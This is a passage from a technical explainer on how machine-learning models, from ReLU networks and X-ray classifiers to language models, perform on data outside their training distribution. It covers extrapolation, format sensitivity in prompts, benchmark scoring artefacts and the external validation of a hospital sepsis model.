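Each term is flat on one side of x = −c_i / w_i and a sloping straight line on the other, so the whole graph consists of straight pieces with a bend at each of these points. Beyond the last bend, the graph continues as a single straight line forever.

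Suppose the network learns y = x² from examples with x between 0 and 1. It approximates the curve with short straight pieces. Close to x = 1 the curve has a slope of about 2, so the last piece lies near the line y = 2x − 1, and the network continues that piece beyond x = 1. It therefore predicts about 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9, and about 19 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. Nothing in the training data was wrong or noisy, and the fit between 0 and 1 may be excellent.

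Although the formula alone would allow further bends beyond x = 1, Xu and colleagues found that the output of a trained ReLU network follows an almost perfectly straight line as soon as inputs leave the training range. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks. Networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions all predicted them poorly outside that range.

More data of the same kind improve the fit within the range they cover. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small ReLU networks on x² between −3 and 3 with 5 to 150 examples. Using 150 examples cut the error within that range to about an eighth, mostly because the network's bends were better placed. Outside the range, the network's last piece still continued in a straight line. In the same study, a network using GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that is common in language models,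 returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000.

Extrapolation succeeds when the true function continues the way the network would extend it anyway. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x|, whose graph is two straight lines, continues it with almost no error, provided the training range includes the corner at zero. Networks can also extrapolate straight-line relationships, but Xu and colleagues found that the training data must vary in every direction. If one input was constant throughout training, the data contained no evidence of its effect, and the network often got that effect wrong. Data from a hospital that has always used one exposure setting have this kind of gap.

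Rocha and colleagues conclude from cases like these that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This condition is reasonable if the model must be exactly right however far an input is from the training data, but it is too strict if the model only has to be useful. The eight X-ray classifiers presumably contained no exact model of how disease produces shadows, yet they kept most of their accuracy on phone-camera images.

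Image classifiers also have thousands of inputs, but they may typically behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. The easier it was to tell the new inputs from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a single constant answer. This was roughly the constant answer with the lowest average training loss. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

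Kang and colleagues' explanation is that training tunes the weights in each layer's weighted sum to respond to patterns common in the training data. These patterns are weaker in an unfamiliar image, so the signal shrinks as it passes from layer to layer, leaving mostly the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the signal near the end of a network to zero and let only the constants through, the output was close to the best constant answer.

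A network that falls back on class frequencies will often seem unsure, but it will seem confident that a patient does not have a rare disease. Only 1.2% of the NIH's X-rays are labelled as showing pneumonia, so a network that drifts to the constant answer will give an unreadable image a 1.2% chance of pneumonia, which looks just like a confident negative result. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the loss so that the constant answer is a safe one. They trained some networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a network has no information about the image, abstaining has the highest expected reward unless one class makes up more than 80% of the data.

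A network's output can follow a straight line in some settings and drift towards a constant in others. Rocha and colleagues restrict the claim of endless growth to networks whose output has no upper or lower limit and that do not rescale their signals internally. The direction of the change in the input probably matters too. Reading a 12-bit file as an 8-bit one multiplies brightness values that the network already responds to, so its score can grow, whereas noise or an unfamiliar drawing style weakens the patterns it responds to. Kang and colleagues report exceptions to the drift, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and say that they cannot yet predict exactly when the drift will occur.

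### Can better training methods fix it?

A different training objective might avoid any shortcuts that ordinary training picks up. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation*, pools the examples from all sources and minimises the average loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the sources apart and looking for features whose relationship with the answer is the same in each.

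Recall that a model can be written as h(g(x)), where g extracts features and h turns them into an answer. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for g and h that

minimise Σ_e R_e(h∘g), subject to h being the best possible final step on top of g for every source e

where R_e is the risk on source e. Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. A shadow on the lung points to the right answer for 75% of patients in both, while the style of the corner token does so for 90% of patients in one hospital and 80% in the other. Ordinary training will lean on the token. At a third hospital, where the token points the right way only 10% of the time, a model that relies on it will be wrong nine times out of ten. IRM has a reason to reject the token. Its odds of being right are 9 to 1 in one hospital and 4 to 1 in the other, so no single weight for it is best in both. The shadow's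 odds are 3 to 1 everywhere.

The constraint is hard to enforce because it contains a separate minimisation for every source. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. IRMv1 measures how much each source's loss would change if all the model's scores were scaled slightly up or down, and penalises the model if this scaling would reduce the loss on any source.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The model must tell low digits from high ones. Colour predicts the training label better than the digit does, but the link between colour and label reverses in the test. Later work found IRMv1 unreliable even on variants of this task. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports the clearest failures in a version where colour's link to the label was stable and the digit's was not.

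*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) gives losses for two versions of the task. In one, ordinary training had a loss of 0.36 on the training data and 1.44 on the test. IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.69 with either of two ways of enforcing the penalty, the same loss as answering "50%" to every image. With one of the two ways, the training loss was also 0.69, which suggests that the model met the constraint by ignoring the image, since a constant answer is the same in every source. A test loss of 0.69 is still better than 1.44, but the paper's ideal reference model reached 0.58. In the other version, IRMv1's best test loss was 0.47, against 0.73 for ordinary training. The paper was promoting a rival method, which had lower test losses on both versions.

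By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, and published scores were hard to compare because researchers used different networks and different ways of choosing settings. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common test called DomainBed from seven image datasets. Each dataset had several sources, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each dataset, they trained networks on all but one source and tested them on the one left out. They compared nine methods, including IRM and ordinary training, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

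Much of the confusion came from how settings were chosen. Every method has settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, and a method has an unfair advantage if they are tuned on labelled data from the new source, because nobody has such data in real use. Developers can instead check settings on held-out data from the training sources, which assumes that the new source will be similar. (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite the bound of Ben-David and colleagues in support of this.) Or they can leave out one training source at a time and test each setting on it, which assumes that the new source will differ from the training sources about as much as they differ from each other.

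Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training reached state-of-the-art accuracy on every dataset. On four of the datasets, it beat the best previously published average by between 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points. That comparison favours ordinary training, because they used larger networks than most earlier work on two of the four. Within DomainBed, however, all the methods used the same networks on a given dataset. Ordinary training still did not solve the problem. On one dataset, it classified 97.8% of photographs correctly when photographs were the hidden source, but only 79.1% of sketches when sketches were the hidden source.

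Later papers tried to explain the result. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) argues that the methods differ mainly in how they trade a good fit against a simple model. It recommends ordinary training with a complexity penalty, and settings chosen by leaving out one source at a time. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) starts from the idea that special penalties raise the error on the training sources, and that this extra error carries over to new ones. It therefore applies the penalty only as far as the training loss allows.

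More recent work has changed what the methods need more than it has overturned the comparison. IRM needs training data sorted by source, whereas the method in Majumdar's *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) needs only the order in which the data were collected. In this method, an imaginary gambler watches the model's features arrive in that order and bets that their distribution is changing. The gambler wins money whenever the features reveal a change, such as a new table colour in a robot's workspace. Training penalises these winnings, which pushes the model towards features that stay the same. Majumdar tested the method on numerical examples and a simulated robot, so it is too early to expect similar results on hospital X-rays.

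Rocha and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that the known repairs work only if someone has built the right structure into the model beforehand. Designing a network to handle any rotation, for example, does not help it handle a change in brightness.

A new format poses a more basic problem because IRM and Majumdar's method both learn what to ignore by comparing one part of the training data with another. If every training hospital supplies digital originals, glare and moiré never appear, and nothing in the data leads either method to make the model ignore them. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave ordinary training some help with this by randomly cropping, recolouring and flipping most of the training images. Such changes can help when they resemble the coming shift, as simulated glare might for phone photographs, but somebody has to foresee the new format first.

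## How changes of format affect language models

Language models are trained on far more formats than an X-ray classifier is. Web text includes tables, lists, exam papers, program code and forum posts, so a large model's training data probably contains many examples of most common layouts. This is a reason to expect that changing the layout without changing the meaning will have little effect.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept each task the same and changed only formatting details, such as spacing, capital letters and separators, in the *prompt* (the text the model receives). Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats, as Sadrieh (2026) reports in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. A gap that large was not typical, and the models tested are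 now several generations old.

### One character between examples

A prompt often begins with a few worked examples that show what form the answer should take. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the examples. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign, on several sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which covers subjects from history to mathematics, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science.

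| Model | MMLU, best separator | MMLU, worst separator | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on ARC-Challenge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 33.7% | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% | 30.8% | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% | 41.5% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.6 |

The researchers could rank any of the three smaller models first on MMLU by choosing the separator. The same change had much less effect on ARC-Challenge, so the size of the effect on one set of questions is a poor guide to its size on another.

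GPT-4o, a commercial model, had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% when an @ sign separated the examples and 33.0% when a question mark did. Its average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The question mark was also Gemma's worst separator. It may work poorly because it already appears inside the questions.

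Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are just as brittle, but their results are more mixed. The 70B version of Llama had smaller gaps than the 8B version on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and a larger gap on CommonsenseQA (40 points against 29).

The separator seems to affect how well a model finds the relevant part of the prompt. In one task, the model had to look up the value for a given key in a list of keys and values in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The researchers' measure of the model's attention to the right key was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces.

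Adding a sentence to the prompt that named the separator helped in every reported case. On CommonsenseQA it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 29.9% to 57.8%, though on ARC-Challenge the gains were 5 points or less. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on text with varied separators did not help. The researchers suspect this was because the fine-tuning data contained no prompts with worked examples, so the model did not see varied separators in that kind of prompt.

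The evidence from medicine is weaker. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded 100 exam questions, for example replacing "fever" with "pyrexia", and gave them to five older models, including GPT-3.5. When the sentence structure changed, the share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95%. The fall was only about five questions in a hundred, although the paper warns of clinically dangerous outputs. It is also unclear whether the measure counts valid responses or correct ones. The formula defines it as the share of valid responses, but a worked example treats a wrong diagnosis as a failure, and the conclusion calls it accuracy. Some rewordings also replaced medical terms with related but not equivalent ones, which could change the right answer.

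### How much of the loss comes from scoring

Each of these scores depends on a program that checks whether the model's response is right. One common type of program compares only the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and takes the highest as the answer. If the model was about to write "The correct option is B", those four probabilities may be a poor guide to its eventual answer. Other programs search the response for a fixed pattern and mark it wrong if the pattern is missing.

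Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. Developers fine-tune chat models on instructions in many wordings, so a collapse in performance after a slight rewording would be surprising. The team gave seven models questions from six sets, using 12 prompt templates for each. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judged whether each response matched the correct answer in meaning.

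On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of models also became more stable. For the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from any two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Two further results make it unlikely that the judge's scores are stable simply because it is lenient. Human annotators largely agreed with its verdicts, and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's (0.959 against 0.965). The problem is therefore poor rules, which a well-designed program can avoid without a language model.

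This casts some doubt on the separator results, because Su and colleagues used a standard scoring program. On ARC-Challenge, their Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44%, while the same model averaged 83% with Hua and colleagues' judge. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures are 61% and 90%. The prompts also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap suggests that the standard program missed many questions that the models could answer. The benefit of naming the separator does not remove this doubt, because the extra sentence might improve the form of the answer as well as its content.

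Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured the two effects side by side. The study put the same questions into five "wrappers", instructions that ask for the answer in a particular form, such as plain text or JSON, a standard format for structured data. If A(w) is a model's accuracy on a task with wrapper w, and P(w) is the share of its responses from which the scoring program can extract an answer, then

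format sensitivity = max A(w) − min A(w)

parseability sensitivity = max P(w) − min P(w)

Averaged over seven tasks, format sensitivity was 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.763 for Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft. Their parseability sensitivities were 0.003 and 0.969. With the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its responses with the marks programmers use to set off a block of code, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. The program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of Phi-4's responses, so the model's accuracy of 0.7% is almost no guide to how many of the questions it could answer.

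Across all combinations of model, task and wrapper, accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.825. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the program counts every unreadable response as wrong, so accuracy can never exceed parseability. Mehta also cut off every response after 24 tokens, which may have caused some of the failures, because a model that began with a few words of explanation could reach the limit before answering. The study included only four models, all older, and the most stable was also by far the largest.

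How much a formatting error matters depends on who or what reads the response. A doctor can still use a correct diagnosis inside a code block, but if a hospital's record system expects JSON and rejects the response, the diagnosis never reaches the patient's file. In that setting, Phi-4's 0.7% is a fair measure of the model and record system together, but fixing the problem takes much less work than retraining. Some providers offer modes that force the output to follow a given structure, and a few lines of code could strip the extra marks.

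### Stable averages, unstable answers

Some sensitivity to format remains even with better scoring. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using the judge raised the correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues' headline figure for that set is 0.90, but it also includes three commercial models. These score well above the open models with any template, which makes the ranking look steadier.

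Their human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA-Diamond, so on nearly half of the questions from the hardest set, the choice of template affected whether the model answered correctly. The models always output their most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause the differences. However, agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard, because a single odd response is enough to break it.

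A model's average score can stay the same across formats even when its results on many individual questions change. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test correctly with one template, and questions 11 to 90 with another. It scores 80% both times, but its results on 20 questions differ. In four models, Sadrieh found that, on average, 54% of the variation on individual questions came from the particular pairing of question and phrasing, so it could not be explained by some phrasings being better than others overall.

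The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly measuring different things. A team comparing two models on a thousand questions can probably rely on one reasonable template and a good scoring method. But a doctor asking about one patient depends on a single answer, and Hua and colleagues' data do not show that a reworded question would get the same one.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

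None of these studies can show how far a prompt is from the training data, because outsiders do not have that data. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch on letter puzzles, in an environment they call DataAlchemy. These are the models that scored 0.01% on the one combination of operations missing from their training. The models had to write out the intermediate string before the answer, so the researchers could see where each attempt went wrong.

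Replacing each letter of APPL with the one 13 places on in the alphabet gives NCCY, and doing the same again returns APPL. A model that had never seen this pair of steps was asked to carry them out. It wrote NCCY correctly, but then moved the first letter to the end instead and answered CCYN, copying the closest combination from its training data. Its intermediate strings were right 100% of the time, but its answers were almost never right.

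Even the 0.01% was a coincidence, because for a string such as ANAN both operations give NANA, so the wrong second step produces the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (0.006%) have this property.

The opposite error also occurred. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on "replace, then move" and tested it on "move, then replace", every final answer was correct but every intermediate string was wrong. The model had carried out the steps in the order it had been trained on, and both orders give the same result. A test that checked only final answers would have missed the error.

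Changes of length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on other four-letter strings and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. They tended to add or drop letters to match the length they were trained on. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on puzzles with exactly two operations. Both then scored 100% on two operations and 0% on a single one, which ought to be easier. With three operations, they scored 0% and 0.26%.

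The format test is harder to interpret. The researchers inserted meaningless tokens into the puzzles, or deleted or replaced some of the original ones. At the lowest noise level, 5%, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% and Qwen3-14B's to 10.0%. Some of this loss comes from missing information rather than the change of format. If APPL loses a P, for example, no model could reliably work out the original string from what remains, so it couldn't reliably give the right answer. Insertions keep all the letters, though, and they did the most harm in the models trained from scratch.

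A very small amount of new data restored much of the lost performance. The models quickly learned to handle previously unseen combinations when these made up 0.015% of the fine-tuning examples. Added examples helped less with unfamiliar arrangements of letters, and only when they were close to the test strings.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning in language models is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Two operations give only four combinations, and training on three of them provides little evidence that the operations are separate parts that can be recombined. Copying the nearest example fits the training data as well as learning each operation does. A version with a third operation, reversing the string, also failed, with 7% and 9% on the missing combination. Training on trillions of words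 covers a vast number of operations combined in many ways, which gives far more support for learning the parts separately.

Fine-tuning existing models on the puzzles only partly answers this objection. It shows that a broadly trained model can still become narrow when its latest training is narrow, but not what LLaMA3-8B could do with the same puzzle before fine-tuning, given the rules in plain English.

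### Training on several formats

If a little new data can repair a gap in the letter puzzles, training on several formats might make a model less sensitive to format in general. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, tried this with 11,842 multiple-choice questions. They wrote each question in multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open formats, with three paraphrases of each, which gave 142,104 items.

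A model counts as solving a question in a given format if it gets at least two of the three paraphrases right. The team measured the share of questions solved in at least one format and the share solved in all four. They call the ratio of the second share to the first cross-format robustness. They kept all versions of each question together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the models were never trained on a test question in another format.

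Before any fine-tuning, GLM4-9B solved 76.69% of the test questions in at least one format but only 12.08% in all four.

| Fine-tuning of GLM4-9B | At least one format | All four formats | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
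| All four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |

Training on all four formats raised the share of questions solved in all four to 19.61%. It also used about twice as many training items as the multiple-choice run, so comparing the two runs is not quite fair. A third experiment matched the amount of training by rewriting only 30% of the questions in all four formats. The share reached 17.0% when the team chose those questions at random, and 17.8% when it chose the ones on which the model's accuracy varied most between formats. More training on multiple choice alone had no effect on this share, so the variety of formats must have caused the improvement.

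The share of questions solved in at least one format is less informative, because lucky guesses inflate it. With four options per question, a model guessing at random on the multiple-choice and true-or-false versions would solve at least one of them about 58% of the time. Guessing also distorts the robustness ratio, which rose from 15.75% to 21.26%.

Fill-in-the-blank questions are much harder to answer by guessing. Of the questions that GLM4-9B solved in that format, it solved 49% in all four formats before training and 60% afterwards. Some of the remaining failures may be due to flawed rewrites. Human annotators judged that 91.7% of the rewritten questions kept the original answer, so a correct response to one of the other 8.3% could be marked wrong.

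Liu and colleagues tested the model trained on four formats only on those formats. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of questions, its accuracy rose by about 1 point on multiple-choice and open questions and barely changed on true-or-false ones. Their closest test of new formats used the model trained only on multiple choice, which gained 1 point on true-or-false questions, stayed level on open ones and lost 2 points on fill-in-the-blank ones.

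The results therefore show that developers can train a model to handle particular formats, but not that training on varied formats prepares it for formats absent from its training data. Leaving out one format at a time, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did with image sources, would test that directly.

The larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats without fine-tuning, more than the 9B model did after fine-tuning. Multi-format training raised the larger model's score to 31.1%.

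Sadrieh's work suggests one reason why simply mixing phrasings may achieve less than it could. Each phrasing of an example implies a slightly different adjustment to the parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings implied changes in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. For each parameter, Sadrieh's method chooses the direction with the larger total proposed change and averages only the changes in that direction. When all of a model's parameters were trained, this nearly halved the variation on individual questions with little loss of accuracy. Most other training methods in the comparison raised accuracy without reliably reducing that variation.

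### Unfamiliar games

A new question format is a mild kind of novelty, and the letter-puzzle experiments tested mostly small models. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test for the most capable models. It consists of small interactive environments, similar to puzzle games, with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the environments.

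When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This fits Zhao and colleagues' picture of models that fail as soon as a task departs from their training. But Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

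The rise shows that the near-zero scores in March did not reflect a lasting limit of language models. It does not show that any one model learned to cope with unfamiliar tasks, because the three scores belong to three different models. The games may also no longer have been out-of-distribution for the later models, since their developers had several months in which they could have trained on similar games. Outsiders cannot check whether they did. If they did, the later models may have succeeded because the games resembled their training data, just as a classifier trained on phone photographs can read phone photographs.

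This uncertainty is also a problem for Zhao and colleagues' theory, which predicts that accuracy falls as tests get further from the training data. They could measure that distance in their puzzles because they had made all the data, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure it for GPT-6 Astra. The model's score of 62.7% counts against the strong version of the claim if the games were far from its training data, but is what the theory would predict if they were close. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed training data prevent a precise test on commercial models.

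On the day of the 62.7% result, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9% for the same model with a different *harness*, the software that passes each state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models. The harness used for the higher score had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it at each step.

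The 37-point gap therefore reflects a change of harness rather than progress over time, and only the lower figure, from the standard test, is suitable for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other models. The higher figure shows that the model could handle nearly all of the games when the software around it suited it, which the standard test alone would not have shown. Changing the harness also differs from changing a separator or rewording a question, because a harness that manages context can affect which earlier moves and observations remain available to the model. The two runs may therefore have differed in the information the model received as well as its layout. Each score describes the model together with its harness, and might not hold if a user connected the same model to different software.

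## What tests on held-out data establish

Scores on held-out data depend on the conditions of the test. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the guarantee of a same-source test as narrow, because it covers only new samples from exactly the same distribution as the training data.

### An estimate with a margin of error

The X-ray classifier in the earlier example got 942 of 1,000 X-rays right. If the cases were independent draws from the training distribution, 94.2% is an estimate of its average accuracy on that distribution. Another thousand X-rays would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such figures typically vary:

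SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of cases, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. An estimate is usually within two standard errors of the truth, so the true accuracy is probably between roughly 92.7% and 95.7%. The margin is much wider for small groups. On the 50 portable X-rays, where the classifier scored 60%, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 46% to 74%.

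Often the hospital cares less about average accuracy than about a rare and serious failure, such as reporting a collapsed lung as normal. Suppose a test of n independent cases turns up no such failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

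The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the resulting bound, 3/n, the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above 3/n, at least one failure would have turned up more than 95% of the time.

A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it allows for one failure, it needs about 47,000 trials.

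The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 30,000 X-rays come from 3,000 patients with ten images each, and the classifier gets either all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. The test then contains only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000.

The bound on the failure rate for any one format depends only on the trials in that format. If 5% of the 30,000 X-rays came from portable machines, the clean run includes 1,500 portable X-rays and bounds their failure rate at 1 in 500. If none of the images was a phone photograph, n is 0 for photographs. Since (1 − p)^0 equals 1 whatever p is, the test doesn't rule out any failure rate on photographs, including 100%.

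### What an average can hide

High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one format. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to extract diagnoses from referral letters, and it gets 98% of typed letters right but only 40% of scanned faxes. If 5% of the letters are faxes, its overall accuracy is 95.1%. If new clinics join and faxes grow to half of all letters, overall accuracy falls to 69%.

The developers could have predicted this by sorting the errors by format. In a test of 1,000 letters, they would expect 19 errors on typed letters and 30 on faxes, so the 5% of letters that were faxes would produce about 61% of the errors.

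Relying on the average could also lead the hospital to choose the wrong model. A second model that gets 96% of typed letters and 70% of faxes right averages 94.7%, slightly less than the first model. On the new mix, it would score 83%.

Sorting errors by format works only for formats that someone has recorded and that appear often enough in the test. For other formats, developers need a shifted test, which uses data that differs from the training data.

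### Changing only the format

The cleanest shifted test changes only the format and keeps the content and correct answer the same, as the phone photographs of X-rays did. A drop in accuracy then can't be due to sicker patients or different labels, provided the correct answer can still be worked out from the new version.

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang and colleagues damaged the text, sound and pictures in 273 questions. Human reviewers examined 19,944 damaged sounds and images, and the researchers kept only the 80.5% that people could still interpret. They also combined several kinds of damage. When the pictures were very noisy, all 14 systems scored lower with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. The study does not establish why, but the result means that developers cannot add up the effects of separate changes to predict how a model will perform when a new scanner alters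 resolution, contrast and noise together.

These tests also cover only the changes somebody thought to include. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe that most image datasets for testing models on shifted data contain just one kind of shift, such as a new background or drawing style.

### A sepsis model at other hospitals

*External validation* tests a finished model on data from an institution that took no part in its development. In a well-known case, Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, sold a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. With that much data,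 sampling error should have been a minor concern.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 843 of the flagged hospitalisations, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model classified about 80% of all hospitalisations correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly, because only 7% involved sepsis.

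Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The two evaluations used different methods, so the move to a new hospital was not the only cause of the difference. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

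The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion, which is of little use as a warning. Epic could have found this problem at its original hospitals by testing only on data from before treatment. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects both a stricter test and a new institution, and the study cannot fully separate their effects.

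A result from Michigan is also a poor guide to how the model performs at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations in which its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

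Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems:

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
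| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUCs roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the alert thresholds do not carry over from one site to another. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 catches 60% of cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than that.

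The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases. All four systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past records, so the study does not show how well it works at a hospital that installs it unchanged. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally.

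### How many hospitals are enough?

The tens of thousands of encounters at each site make each AUC precise to within about 0.01, but differences between sites matter far more when predicting the AUC at a fifth hospital. The four AUCs average 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.046. If AUCs at similar hospitals followed a bell curve, a 95% prediction range for the fifth would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. This range is only a rough guide because the four systems were not a random sample. Testing another 200,000 patients at the same sites would hardly narrow it.

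The rule of three applies to hospitals as well. If a model works acceptably at all ten hospitals that try it, it could still fail at up to 26% of such hospitals (the exact 95% upper bound), even if the ten were a random sample.

Developers with data from several sources can approximate external validation before release by training on all but one source and testing on the one left out, for each source in turn, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did with image classifiers. With five hospitals, this gives five scores, each from a model tested on a hospital it wasn't trained on. The developers will probably then train the released model on all five, so none of the scores comes from testing that exact model. The scores estimate how well the training procedure works for a new hospital that resembles the existing ones.

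Held-out data usually has the same format as the training data. If all five hospitals supply digital originals, leaving each one out in turn does not test how the model performs on phone photographs.

### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

The mathematical bounds discussed earlier allow almost any accuracy on new data, but Miller and colleagues found a much more regular pattern in practice. They trained more than 3,000 models, from older methods such as nearest neighbours to modern deep networks, and tested each on familiar and shifted data. On many datasets, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data, and the two accuracies, plotted against each other, lay close to a line. This pattern became known as *accuracy on the line*.

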